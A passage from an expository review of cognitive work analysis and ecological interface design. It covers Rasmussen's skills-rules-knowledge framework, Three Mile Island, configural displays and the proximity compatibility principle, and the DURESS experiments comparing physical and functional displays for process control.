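There is little guidance for the later phases. *Two Methods for Control Task Analysis* describes two ways of doing the second phase that had both worked in practice, and reports that analysts had few instructions to follow. Cornelissen, Salmon and colleagues considered the later phases relatively neglected. They offered a method for the third in *A structured approach to the strategies analysis phase of cognitive work analysis* and tried it out on an Apple iPod.

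Even in the first phase, analysts have disagreed about what belongs in the model, a question designers must settle before they design a display for supervising automation. Vicente defined a work domain as independent of any particular worker or automation, and some readers concluded that a model must leave out automatic controllers. Naikar argues that it can include their relatively permanent properties but not their behaviour. On this view, the hierarchy for the small plant could include a level controller and its capabilities, but not the valve movements it makes during a start-up.

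Naikar responded to the lack of guidance by reviewing hundreds of publications for the most useful ways of building work domain models. The guide that Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan published in 2005 set out a series of steps. Naikar later replaced the steps with questions that analysts can take up in any order and return to, because experienced analysts work that way. However, this change may also make two novices more likely to arrive at different models.

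### Time, proof and unfinished analyses

Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013), in *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, note that a work domain analysis can require extensive interviews, document reviews and observation. They explored whether one analysis could serve two domains, which would save some of that time and effort.

It is also hard to show that the effort is worthwhile. Naikar reviewed four Australian defence projects that had used the framework for problems other than displays, such as training and choosing between system designs. All four produced results that other methods had not, but none tested empirically whether people performed better.

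One of the four was a team design for an airborne early warning aircraft. The air force adopted it after experts had judged it better than the alternatives they had considered, and the defence department changed the aircraft's specifications to suit the design before signing a contract, at no extra cost. Nobody could test the design because the aircraft did not yet exist. Even a later success would be hard to interpret, because a crew might do well thanks to good displays rather than the way the team was organised. Naikar accepts influence on a project and a unique contribution to it as measures of usefulness, as industry commonly does. These measures show that customers found the analysis persuasive, but they do not show that it was right.

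Most research has concentrated on the first phase. Naikar and Elix defend a shorter analysis on practical grounds. They argue that because work domain analysis covers both foreseen and unforeseen situations, a team with limited time can base the division of work on it alone. However, the team may then never ask which tasks recur or which methods operators could use. Ecological interface design in its original form also uses only part of the framework. It bases the content of a display on the abstraction hierarchy and the form on the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, which belongs to the fifth phase.

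## Three levels of behaviour, three design principles and Gibson's psychology

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (Rasmussen, 1983) divides behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels according to how people represent the constraints of their surroundings.

In skill-based behaviour, a person forms an intention and the body carries it out smoothly without conscious control, as in cycling or handwriting. Such movements are too fast to correct errors one by one, so the body relies on an internal model of how things move and uses the senses mainly to update it. Rasmussen cited an experiment by Pew in which people tracked a regular back-and-forth movement. At a frequency somewhere between 0.5 and 1 cycle per second, they stopped correcting errors and began to generate the pattern themselves.

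In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. People can usually state the rule, but they often leave its goal implicit and keep using it because it has worked before. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits, so the person has to set a goal, think of possible plans and test them by trial and error or by reasoning from a mental model of the system.

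The three levels operate together. A driver may steer by skill, give way by rule and think about a detour within a minute. The boundary between skills and rules also shifts with training and attention. The distinction between the three levels has influenced work well beyond display design. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that James Reason later built his model of human error on it.

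### One gauge, three readings

People also take in information differently at each level, as what Rasmussen called signals, signs or symbols. He used a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve to show that one instrument can supply all three.

An operator holding the flow at a set point reads the needle as a signal. Its only meaning is the error, the gap between the needle and the mark, which the operator keeps small by continuously adjusting the valve.

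The same needle is a sign when the operator uses it to choose which rule to apply. If the valve is open, the operator does nothing when the needle is at the set point and adjusts the flow when it is elsewhere. If the valve is closed, the operator recalibrates the meter when the needle is not at its resting position.

Suppose the operator recalibrates the meter and it still shows a flow with the valve closed. No rule covers this case, so the operator has to read the needle as a symbol, representing a quantity of water that must be going somewhere, and may suspect a leak. The recalibration rule could not have led to this idea, because it connects a needle position to an action and contains nothing about water. In general, people cannot use signs to create new rules or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

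Rasmussen added that how a person reads an instrument generally depends on what they intend and expect, not on how it presents the information. A good graphic can make it easier to reason about the plant, but an operator may still treat the graphic as a set of cues for familiar actions.

### When a familiar cue misleads

The recalibration rule works well as long as meters drift more often than valves leak. When a valve leaks, the needle looks the same as when the meter has drifted, so the operator recalibrates the meter even though the valve is at fault. Recalibrating by simply resetting the needle would also remove the evidence of the leak.

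Something similar happened at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure, and a high level in it normally means the system has plenty of water. But the relief valve at the top of the tank had stuck open, and the level stayed high while the whole system was losing water. In testimony to Congress that Rasmussen quoted, an operator named Frederick said he had taken the high reading to mean there was too much water. He was reading the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. His colleague Faust said the crew had kept trying to decide which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

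The operators had reason to blame their instruments and procedures, so their testimony is not neutral evidence. But it fits two separate difficulties that Rasmussen describes. People find it hard to stop reading an indication as a sign, and hard to give up looking for a rule that does not exist.

### The three principles

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed one design principle for each level of behaviour:

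1. For skills, the display should let operators control the plant by manipulating what they see on the screen, and it should group information into parts and wholes in the same way as their movements.
2. For rules, the display should provide a consistent one-to-one mapping between the constraints of the work domain and the perceptual cues.
3. For knowledge, the display should represent the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, which then serves as an external model for reasoning.

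With practice, people combine small movements into larger ones that they perform as a unit. Under the second half of the first principle, the display should likewise combine small elements into larger shapes that an operator can perceive and act on as a unit.

Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that they gave action less attention than perception, partly because researchers knew little about manual control of slow systems. Their DURESS display lets operators see the plant at every level of the hierarchy but act only on individual components. They imagined a display on which an operator could, for example, change an energy flow and leave the valve settings to a control program. They called it "a tall order" for the program to change one function without disturbing the others.

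Vicente's textbook recommends acting on the display whenever possible. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, would change this to "whenever appropriate", because a pilot flying by hand in turbulence needs a solid control stick.

The second principle deals with misleading cues. A high pressurizer level can accompany either too much water in the system or too little. A cue tied to the total amount of water would distinguish the two cases. It would show the constraint itself instead of a symptom that usually goes with it, so operators could keep acting by rule, with little effort, and be right more often. This works only if the designer has identified the constraint and the computer can calculate it from the available sensors.

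The third principle makes up for the limits of unaided reasoning. Rasmussen observed that people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they work through a network of causes as a chain of simple steps and seldom go back to try another path. To cope, they group elements together, switch to a more abstract description, or reuse the solution to a similar problem. A display based on the hierarchy does the grouping and abstracting for them, so they have less to hold in memory.

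### Easy when possible, thorough when necessary

The principles are meant to support all three levels without forcing people to a higher one than the task demands, an aim Rasmussen and Vicente had stated in 1988. A conventional panel often forces people to a higher level, for example when an operator has to work out from separate flow readings whether a tank is filling too quickly. If the display shows the balance between inflow and outflow directly, the same task may require only a glance and a small adjustment.

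The two parts of the aim can conflict. The display that is easiest to use in routine work might leave out detail that an operator needs to solve a problem. Vicente and Rasmussen would then give priority to problem solving, because both the danger and the need for help are greatest when operators have to reason. They left the question of whether designers face this trade-off to future research.

### Affordances and smart instruments

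James Gibson, the American psychologist whose work gave the method its name, studied how people and animals perceive their surroundings as they move about. An affordance, in his terms, is something the environment makes possible for a particular actor. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. Gibson argued that people perceive affordances directly, because the light reaching their eyes already contains the information they need. In his view, they don't first measure the height of the ledge and then work out whether they can sit on it.

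Driving provides an example with numbers. Van Paassen and colleagues note that visual angles and the rates at which they grow specify the limits of safe travel. If an obstacle takes up a small angle θ of the driver's view and the driver approaches at constant speed, the time until contact is approximately

t = θ / (dθ/dt)

An obstacle that spans 0.02 radians and grows by 0.005 radians per second is therefore about 4 seconds away. The driver does not need to know its size, its distance or the speed of approach.

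Vicente and Rasmussen took smart instruments as their model. Runeson's example of one, the polar planimeter, also measures area without taking the simpler measurements first. It has two arms joined by a hinge. One end is fixed to the table, and the user moves a pointer at the other end once around the outline of a figure. A small wheel on the pointer's arm rolls when the arm moves sideways and slides when it moves lengthwise. If the fixed end is outside the figure, the area equals the length of the pointer's arm times the net distance the wheel has rolled. With a 20 cm arm and 5 cm of rolling, for example, the area is 100 cm². The wheel's scale can give the area directly, so the user needs no formula.

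A plant also has regularities that a display can exploit, namely its purposes, the laws of physics and the limits of its equipment. Gibson studied how light specifies affordances that already exist. Vicente and Rasmussen described the designer's job as the inverse, which is to work out the plant's affordances and then create a display that specifies them.

Researchers had mostly studied affordances one at a time. To fill this gap in Gibson's work, Vicente and Rasmussen arranged his examples in a hierarchy, with survival and pleasure at the top and objects and surfaces at the bottom. The higher levels determine which of the lower ones matter. For example, whether you can swim across a lake matters if you want to reach the other side, but not if you want a drink.

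One difficulty with the comparison to smart instruments is that they work well because they are specialised. A planimeter, for example, cannot measure a perimeter. An operator facing an unanticipated event does not know in advance what will need measuring, so a general-purpose instrument like the ruler seems more suitable.

Vicente and Rasmussen could reply that mass and energy balances hold in every event, so a display that specialises in them is not limited to particular tasks. This is a good reply for faults that upset a balance, but operators may also need the original readings for other faults. In the Perspicacity essay *What does an ‘Ecological Interface’ look like?*, John Flach, one of the method's developers, recommends showing both, with the detailed data nested inside larger patterns.

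### Whether perception through a computer can be direct

Nobody has to design the light that reaches the eye from our surroundings, but a display shows only what a designer has selected, sensors have measured and a computer has calculated. Gibson recognised that perception through instruments lacks what he called "reality testing". If you doubt what you see across a room, you can walk over and look again, but an operator can't check what a display shows about the system by moving closer to the screen.

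Vicente and Rasmussen accepted that operators have to trust the designer, but they followed Gibson in treating directness as a matter of degree. Looking through a telescope is less direct than looking at something nearby, because the viewer cannot explore the object by moving around it, and looking at a plant through a computer is less direct still. Infrared goggles lose colour but preserve shape, which is what someone walking in the dark needs. An ecological display should preserve whatever matters for control, so that operators have less to infer and feel that they are controlling the plant instead of a computer.

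This is a reasonable answer to the psychological question, but a display can be easy to read, with very little inference required, and still be wrong, as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island was. A feeling of directness does not guarantee accuracy either. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, attributed that feeling partly to a short distance between what users intend and what the machine offers. Gaver, writing about affordances in technology, pointed out that a vertical door handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked. Similarly, a valve symbol on a screen may look as if it will open when the real valve has seized.

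Later work in ecological psychology gives the borrowing somewhat firmer support. According to *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition* (2018), perceptual information can rest on any regularity that makes one thing likely given another, not only on laws such as those of optics. Examples include the causal process behind an X-ray image and the convention of driving on the right. By this standard, a display can inform perception as long as it reliably reflects the plant's state, but an unforeseen fault may break that connection.

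Van Paassen and colleagues see the power of a good display in how professionals talk when they use it. They begin to name the things that the shapes on the screen represent, and these names start to replace the words for the shapes. This may well mean that they understand the work better, but it could also make them less likely to ask what the designer left out.

### Common misreadings

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) responded to concerns about usability and misconceptions that had arisen in the method's first 25 years. They expected the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers focused on supporting "productive thinking".

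Vicente and Rasmussen were designing for experienced operators who had gone through rigorous training and would use the display every day, so the word is misleading if it suggests that the displays are simple or intuitive. They hoped operators would learn much about the plant from the display itself, but still considered instruction necessary, especially for faults.

The displays also do not have to match the way their users already think. The Perspicacity essay describes a display that shows pilots an aircraft's energy during landing. The idea came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they used energy as feedback, and most pilots doubted that the display would help. Flach's aim is to change how people think about the problem. Designers who take this approach cannot rely on users' approval, which makes it more important to test performance. *An Ecological Approach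 to Interface Design* (Flach, Vicente and colleagues, 1998) therefore called the method use-centred and gave user-centred design a supporting role.

People often ask Flach what an ecological interface looks like. He considers the question impossible to answer, because the method is a way of exploring a work domain and does not prescribe particular graphics. His examples, which cover a water-heating plant, a landing aircraft, a patient's risk of heart disease and a military battle, look very different from one another.

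Van Paassen and colleagues reject another misreading, that operators should always work at the lowest possible level. Their example is a display for avoiding other aircraft, which marks unsafe combinations of heading and speed. A pilot could simply choose a point outside the marked areas, but a computer that issued commands would serve that purpose equally well. In their experiments, pilots usually studied the conflict before acting, and said they preferred this insight to commands. Their behaviour suggests that the display supported reasoning as well as quick action, though their preference does not show that they flew more safely.

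The principles can also lose their original meaning when designers apply them elsewhere. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends ecological interface design for AI assistants and restates all three principles, but its version of the third requires only that the screen show the system's key relationships and leaves out the hierarchy. In one of its examples, a coding assistant should take account of the natural sequence of programming tasks. This may be good advice, but it starts from the user's tasks, whereas ecological interface design starts from the work domain.

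## Drawing a system's constraints as shapes on a screen

The principles of ecological interface design require a display to match its cues to the constraints of the work domain, but they don't specify what to draw. For DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen started from the plant's equations. An equation limits which values can occur together, and so does the geometry of a shape. A designer can therefore look for a shape whose geometry limits the values in the same way as the equation.

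A configural display is a graphic that combines several variables in one shape. The term comes from laboratory work on attention, which Haarbauer (2001) reviews in *Proximity Compatibility in Medical Diagnosis Displays*. In the 1970s, the psychologists Wendell Garner and James Pomerantz sorted the dimensions of a picture by how strongly they interact. Colour and form are separable, because a polygon can change colour and keep its form. Hue and brightness are integral, because neither can exist without the other. Configural dimensions can exist separately, but together they produce emergent features, such as symmetry, parallel lines or the angle between two strokes.

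An emergent feature can replace a calculation. In Haarbauer's example, a viewer wants to know how far a car has travelled. If the display shows the speed and time as numbers, the viewer has to multiply them. The display can instead draw a rectangle whose height is the speed and whose width is the time, so that its area is the distance. The viewer then doesn't have to multiply, but can only estimate the area roughly.

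Drawing constraints as shapes helps only if the visible relation matches a relation in the domain that matters for control. This match is called semantic mapping. Flach and Bennett (1992), in *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems*, complained that a proliferation of terms had hidden how much researchers agreed. They argued that the critical characteristic of a graphic for problem solving is that its geometric constraints reflect the functional constraints of the process.

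### The mass balance as a funnel

Vicente and Rasmussen drew the mass balance of a reservoir, dV/dt = (I − O) / ρ, as a trapezoid. The top edge's length is the inflow I, the bottom edge's length is the outflow O, and the fixed height is the density ρ. One side is vertical, and the other shifts sideways by I − O over the height ρ, so its lean is (I − O)/ρ, the rate of change of the volume.

Suppose 1 cm on the screen stands for 0.1 kg per second. With 0.5 kg flowing in and 0.3 kg flowing out each second, the top edge is 5 cm long and the bottom edge 3 cm. The resulting trapezoid looks like a funnel, and the reservoir gains 0.2 litres a second. When the flows are equal, the side is vertical and the volume should hold steady. When the bottom is wider than the top, the volume should fall. A scale beside the trapezoid shows the volume.

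The energy balance is shown with the same kind of graphic, but its top edge has a light part for the energy in the feedwater and a dark part for the energy from the heater.

The funnel is easy to understand but not very sensitive. At the scale above, a surplus of 0.01 kg per second moves the side by only a millimetre, although it adds 36 litres in an hour.

### Turning energy into temperature

Rearranging the temperature equation, T = E / (ρcV), gives the stored energy as E = (ρcV) × T. For a given volume V, plotting energy on the vertical axis against temperature on the horizontal axis gives a straight line through the origin with slope ρcV. You can find the temperature by going across from the energy to the line and then straight down.

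The DURESS display has a diagonal line between the mass and energy graphics. A horizontal bar of fixed length, with a ball at its end, sits at the height of the water level and sets the diagonal's angle. As the water rises, the diagonal becomes steeper, so the same energy corresponds to a lower temperature.

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 kg of water at 40 °C and receives 10 kg at 10 °C, while no water leaves and no heat escapes. The table gives energy relative to 0 °C, with a specific heat capacity c of 4.2 kJ per kilogram per degree.

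| | Mass | Stored energy | Slope of the diagonal | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 kg | 16,800 kJ | 420 kJ/°C | 40 °C |
| After the cold water | 110 kg | 17,220 kJ | 462 kJ/°C | 37.3 °C |
| After reheating | 110 kg | 18,480 kJ | 462 kJ/°C | 40 °C |

While the cold water runs in, the top of the mass graphic grows wider than the bottom. The volume rises by a tenth, and the diagonal steepens by the same proportion. The stored energy rises by only 2.5 per cent, so the horizontal line from the energy scale meets the diagonal sooner and drops onto the temperature scale at 37.3 instead of 40.

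When the operator turns up the heater, the energy rises but the diagonal does not move. Vicente and Rasmussen expected that operators who could see this one-way effect would learn more quickly to settle the volume first, which fixes the diagonal, and then heat the water until the line lands between the two marks around the target temperature.

The rest of the display covers the other levels of the abstraction hierarchy. Bars show the flow through each valve, and small triangles beside them show the settings. The operator changes a setting by dragging its triangle with a mouse.

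The diagonal is probably harder to learn than the funnel, because nothing in everyday life works like it. Vicente and Rasmussen called the whole display an initial prototype and expected experiments to improve its form.

### Tracing a wrong temperature

When a reservoir's temperature changes unexpectedly, the operator can use these graphics to follow the links of the hierarchy and narrow the search for the cause to one part of the plant without any arithmetic. If the diagonal has moved, the operator checks the mass balance. Otherwise, the operator checks the energy balance, looking at whether the top or bottom edge of its graphic has changed. If the top edge has changed, the operator checks whether the light part for the feedwater or the dark part for the heater is responsible.

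The procedure works best when only one thing has gone wrong. If the heater weakens while extra cold water is entering, the diagonal moves and draws attention to the mass balance, so the operator has to remember to check the energy balance as well.

The mass balance equation does not include leaks, so a leak appears on the screen as a contradiction that the operator has to notice. The side of the trapezoid can stand vertical, which indicates a steady volume, while the volume is falling.

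### A striking shape with no useful meaning

A radial polygon is a common way to show many variables in one figure. Each variable has its own spoke, and lines join the readings to make a closed shape. Designers have used these polygons in medicine, and have used a similar display to present safety information in nuclear power plants.

Suppose a designer plots four readings from one reservoir on scales from 0 to 100, with the same scale for both flows. Inflow points up, outflow right, level down and temperature left. With an inflow of 80, an outflow of 50, a level of 80 and a temperature of 50, the readings form a symmetrical diamond. The shape looks orderly even though the inflow is far greater than the outflow and the reservoir, already rather full, is filling quickly. If the operator cuts the inflow to 50, the volume holds steady but the diamond becomes lopsided.

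The left and right halves match when the outflow reading happens to equal the temperature reading, but no law governing the plant connects the two. If the designer swaps the spokes for outflow and level, the upper and lower halves match exactly when inflow equals outflow. Both versions show the same data in the same kind of graphic, but the operator can learn something useful from the symmetry only in the second.

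Designers can also scale the spokes so that the plant's normal state produces a regular polygon, which makes departures from normal easy to notice. But a planned change in demand may distort the polygon as much as a fault does.

### The proximity compatibility principle

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues at the University of Illinois approached display design in terms of how people divide their attention. *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Wickens, 1991) summarised several years of this work and stated the proximity compatibility principle. The principle is that a display should combine pieces of information that people must combine to do a task and, as a corollary, keep apart information they need to use separately.

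Wickens and Melody Carswell developed the principle further in *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995). Items can have "proximity" because they are close together, share a colour, have lines connecting them or form parts of one object. They considered the single object the strongest form, partly because people seem to take in an object's features more or less at once but have to inspect separate indicators in turn.

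The principle and semantic mapping often lead to the same design. For example, both favour showing inflow and outflow together. They differ over whether joining variables into an object helps in itself, or only when the object has an emergent feature that matches the task. If the second view is right, separate bars arranged to produce such a feature could work just as well.

In an early experiment, people detected system failures faster with polygons than with separate bars. Wickens, Boles and colleagues, in *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*, asked eight students to watch two simulated systems, each with two inputs that determined one output. Now and then, a coefficient in one system's equation drifted, and the students had to detect which system had failed. When the systems added their inputs, the students took 3.9 seconds with polygons and 5.1 seconds with bars.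 When the systems multiplied their inputs, the students took 3.0 and 4.4 seconds. The two displays covered the same visual angle, so differences in how far the students had to move their eyes probably don't explain the result.

### Whether the object or the feature helps

Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988), in *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, showed that whether an object display outperforms a bar graph depends on the bar graph's design. When a bar graph had a strong emergent feature that matched the relation people had to monitor, they performed better with it than with a triangle display that had beaten weaker bar graphs in earlier research. Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989), in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, reported the same finding from two studies and could not replicate or generalise the earlier advantage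 of object displays. The two papers share three authors and may share some data, so perhaps they should not count as independent evidence.

Separate bars can have an emergent feature, such as a straight line formed by their tops. Suppose a system's output should equal the average of its two inputs. If the output bar stands midway between the input bars on a common baseline, the tops of the three bars lie on a straight line whenever the system is working. Inputs of 40 and 80 with an output of 60 produce a straight line, while an output of 70 bends the line at the middle bar. If the designer moves the output bar to one end or staggers the baselines, the line disappears, although each bar still shows the same value.

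Haarbauer notes that several of the studies in which objects outperformed bar graphs, including one by Carswell and Wickens in 1987, used staggered bars intended to remove emergent features. The comparison was therefore partly between displays with and without those features. Buttigieg and Sanderson tested this more directly with objects in 1991. By Haarbauer's account, whether an object outperformed a bar graph depended on whether the object had a useful emergent feature.

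Emergent features can also explain some of Wickens's own results. In one experiment, participants judged evidence by its reliability and its diagnostic value, which combine by multiplication. They did better with a rectangle, whose area is the product of its sides, than with bars. In another, participants averaged five changing values and did better with a pentagon, whose overall size roughly follows the average. But when participants had to detect abnormal heat flow among five heated chambers, separate bars seemed to work better than a pentagon or a schematic face.

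Wickens and Carswell later gave emergent features a larger role in their principle, which reduced the disagreement between the two sides. The evidence for the other forms of proximity is weak. Haarbauer's review found little consistent benefit from placing related items closer together or giving them the same colour.

The emergent features account also failed a test designed by its own supporters. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992), in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, compared three displays and predicted that people would detect failures best with the one whose emergent feature matched the task. In the first experiment, participants' speed and accuracy did not differ between displays. The participants might not have discovered what the feature meant, so the experimenters explained it to a second group and advised them on how to use it. Speed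 did differ between displays in this group, but participants were not fastest with the display whose feature matched the task.

This result means that a designer can get the mapping right and still not produce the best display. Other properties of the graphic evidently affect what people notice, and the theory of ecological interface design does not yet specify them.

Later comparisons are somewhat more favourable to matching features. In *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015) had people identify a system's state from four displays. People did best with a new configural display based on ecological principles, followed by a bar graph, plain numbers and a polar graphic (a kind of radial polygon). The polar graphic was a single object, so it should have done well if objects help in themselves. However, the researchers had designed the best-performing display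 themselves.

Haarbauer's experiment had the opposite result for polygons. Its tasks were modelled on a system for tracking sepsis in intensive care patients. Each typical state of the illness has a characteristic pattern across up to 17 measurements. Participants performed better with the polygon than with bars or numbers when all the measurements were equally useful for the diagnosis. When some were more useful than others, the polygon's advantage shrank but did not disappear. A plausible reason is that the overall outline matters in this task, whereas a plant operator usually needs to see a specific relation, such as the difference between two flows.

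Earlier studies of diagnosis with four variables had favoured bar graphs over polygons. Haarbauer noted that the bar graphs had grid lines at exactly the values that separated the diagnoses, while the polygons had no equivalent marks. The grid lines may therefore have affected the results as much as the choice between bars and polygons.

### Reading a single value from a combined shape

An operator who sees that the mass balance is wrong may next need to know the exact inflow. In its strong form, the proximity compatibility principle predicts that a combined shape is better than separate displays for combining values but worse for reading a single one. The weak form predicts only that the combined shape's advantage is smaller when people need a single value. This is compatible with many more results, so it is harder to refute.

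Wickens reports some evidence that combining attributes into one shape is less useful when people don't need all of them. The rectangle in the experiment on judging evidence lost its advantage when participants had to attend to only one of the two attributes. In an experiment with three cues, a triangle and separate bars worked equally well while all the cues mattered, but bars were better once one cue became irrelevant. Haarbauer reports that Bennett, Toms and Woods also found the predicted pattern in 1993, when they compared an object display with a bar graph on tasks that involved combining variables or recalling one of them.

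Bennett and Flach (1992), in *Graphical Displays*, reviewed research on whether a single display could serve both purposes and concluded that the results did not rule it out. Haarbauer counts 39 experiments in the review and reads it as showing that objects tended to do better on both kinds of task, with weak signs of a further advantage when people had to combine values. Bennett and Flach also stressed that an operator's tasks concern the domain and not the visual features, so finding the longest line on a screen is useful only if its length represents something in the plant.

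Emergent features can distort people's judgments of single values as well as hide those values. Peebles (2008), in *The effect of emergent features on judgments of quantity*, asked people to compare individual values in radial polygons, bar graphs and line graphs. All three produced errors that resembled familiar geometric illusions. In a second experiment, people had to combine several values, and they performed worst with the polygon, which should have been best for this task. Their responses suggested that they read some polygon shapes as a whole and others value by value.

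The DURESS display keeps separate scales for flows, volume, energy and temperature next to the combined shapes. An operator can see from the lean of the trapezoid that the reservoir is filling, then read the inflow from its own scale. The separate scales take up screen space, which matters more in a plant with thousands of sensors.

In *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, Upton, Doherty and O'Regan tested a different solution on data from 300 simulated sensors in a semiconductor factory, covering 20 measurements on each of 15 machines. The existing chart plotted the readings as icons against a common scale. The redesign arranged them in a grid of machines and measurements, replaced exact readings with a few ranges, and made icons larger and more vivid when they were off target. Twenty people with no experience of the work tried both designs.

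When one or two sensors were off target, participants found them faster and with fewer errors on the grid than on the old chart. The researchers had expected the old chart to be better for this task, because people generally read quantities most accurately from positions on a common scale. Icons in the old chart could cover one another, and their number may have hidden the abnormal ones. Participants also generally did better with the grid in three other tasks, such as finding machines with at least three faulty readings. All the tasks involved finding abnormal readings, not reporting their values. An engineer who needed an exact value would have to look for it elsewhere.

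## The DURESS experiments

In a 1991 thesis, Vicente compared two displays for DURESS, the simulated plant with two reservoirs. The P ("physical") display was a mimic display, a diagram of the pipes, pumps, valves and heaters. It showed 16 variables: the component settings and each reservoir's volume, temperature and demand. The P+F ("physical and functional") display showed these and 18 more, including the flows and the mass and energy balances, many of them in combined shapes. Nearly all later DURESS experiments also compared P and P+F interfaces.

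### Recalling and diagnosing

Engineers usually evaluate control room displays by having experienced operators deal with faults in a simulator. Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, objected that such operators have learned through practice to recognise these faults by familiar cues, so the test shows little about how well a display supports reasoning. He therefore recruited people who had never run the plant. Twelve were "theoretical experts", graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering, and twelve were novices, graduate students from outside science and engineering. On a 20-question test about DURESS, the experts averaged 14.7 correct answers and the novices 9.6.

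The method of measuring recall came from research on chess. Strong players who see a position for a few seconds can reconstruct it far better than weak players, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Recall therefore reflects how much sense a person can make of a scene. Vicente reasoned that a display that helps experts understand a plant should also help them remember its state.

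On each trial, participants watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds without controlling it. They then estimated all 34 variables, including the 18 that the P display had not shown, and answered questions about what had happened. Half of the trials came from the simulation and showed a steady plant, a mismatch between supply and demand, a leak, a blocked valve or a change in feedwater temperature. For the other half, Vicente mixed the histories of variables from different trials, so the plant on the screen broke most of its physical laws. Everyone used both displays and received no feedback.

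Participants diagnosed events more accurately with the P+F display than with the P display. This held for all three of Vicente's scoring methods: telling scrambled trials from real ones, also separating faults from normal running, and naming the exact event. On naming the event, 11 of the 12 experts did better with P+F and none did better with P. Seven novices did better with P+F and four with P. Experts may have gained more than novices. A test that counted individuals showed a difference between the groups, but an analysis of variance did not. Vicente preferred the first test but accepted that the conflicting results ruled out a firm conclusion.

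The recall results are harder to interpret. People remembered the physical variables better with the P display, which gave them fewer things to watch, and the functional variables better with the P+F display. The second result is expected, since P users never saw those variables. Vicente replied that participants who recalled the functional variables more accurately also tended to diagnose better. The correlation between recall error and the simplest diagnosis score was −0.41 for functional variables and −0.20 for physical ones. Only the first was statistically significant, and barely. With 24 participants, the difference between the correlations could well be due to chance.

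Vicente also checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another under the plant's normal equations. After using the P+F display, people gave consistent answers for real trials and less consistent ones for scrambled trials, as they should have. After using the P display, they were about equally consistent on both. This may be partly because P users had to work out the 18 missing values. If they used the normal equations to do so, their answers would be consistent even when the plant's values were not. An operator who fills the gaps in a conventional panel by assuming the plant is healthy may miss a fault for the same reason.

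The experts' estimates were more accurate than the novices' by 5.3 per cent of the scale on normal trials, 3.0 per cent on fault trials and 1.7 per cent on scrambled trials, which supports a basic premise of ecological interface design. Vicente proposed that expertise helps recall to the extent that a situation contains constraints relevant to the goal. A leak violates only one or two of the plant's usual equations, so an expert can still use the rest. On this account, knowledge of the constraints remains useful during a fault that a person has never seen before.

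### Weeks and months of practice

The thesis tested people who barely knew the displays, unlike real operators, who use theirs every day. Pawlak and Vicente (1996) therefore used DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, and gave participants four weeks of practice. By then, the P and P+F groups performed equally well in normal operation, but P+F users detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

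Pawlak and Vicente also had participants do a second task while controlling the plant. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources, and the results suggested that P users relied more on verbal resources and P+F users more on spatial ones. A display that replaces reasoning with perception should have this effect. But because it shifts mental load to spatial resources rather than removing it, an operator who also has to watch a map or a video feed might gain less.

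Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente extended the comparison to six months, during which participants started up the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with faults. They reported in 1996 that the two groups' average performance hardly differed in normal operation. But P users were less consistent, and even after five and a half months some trials took them up to twice as long. In a real plant, an occasional very slow start-up may matter more than a small difference in the average.

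*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports the results for routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the P+F group detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, but individuals differed substantially. At the end of the study, each group controlled the plant with the other group's interface.

Maddox published a critique of the study in 1996, and the authors replied. Only a handful of people took part, so one or two unusually able participants could account for much of a difference between the groups. Small samples are hard to avoid in long experiments, since each participant has to come back for months.

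Faults in an interactive simulation also test participants unevenly, because a fault's effect depends on what a participant is doing when it occurs. Christoffersen and colleagues made this point about their own study, and Hajdukiewicz and Vicente repeat it in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*. If a valve on one feedwater stream sticks, a participant who relies on that stream is in trouble, while another who has shut it off may never notice. Such differences would tend to average out in large groups but may not in small ones.

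### Who gains from the display

The large differences between individuals raised the question of who benefits from a P+F interface. In *Making the most of ecological interface design*, Torenvliet, Jamieson and Vicente (2000) used eight regression analyses to look for predictors of performance among demographic data, type of interface, type of instruction and scores on two tests of cognitive style. People performed best when they had both an ecological interface and a high score for holist thinking, which they took to mean an ability to think in terms of relations. This combination was the strongest and most consistent predictor of performance.

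Torenvliet suggested that plants might consider this when they select operators. That seems premature because an analysis that tries many predictors will sometimes find one that fits by chance, although the same combination did well across several of the regressions. Selection would also be a poor remedy if people can learn to think this way.

The six-month study offers some evidence on learning. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente tested participants' knowledge of the plant and concluded that the P+F interface could produce well-organised knowledge and good performance, but only in people who reflected on its feedback. Those who attended only to surface features could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. This supports Rasmussen's warning about operators who treat a good graphic as a set of cues. Such operators can learn to keep a line vertical without asking what it represents.

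### Changing how fast the plant responds

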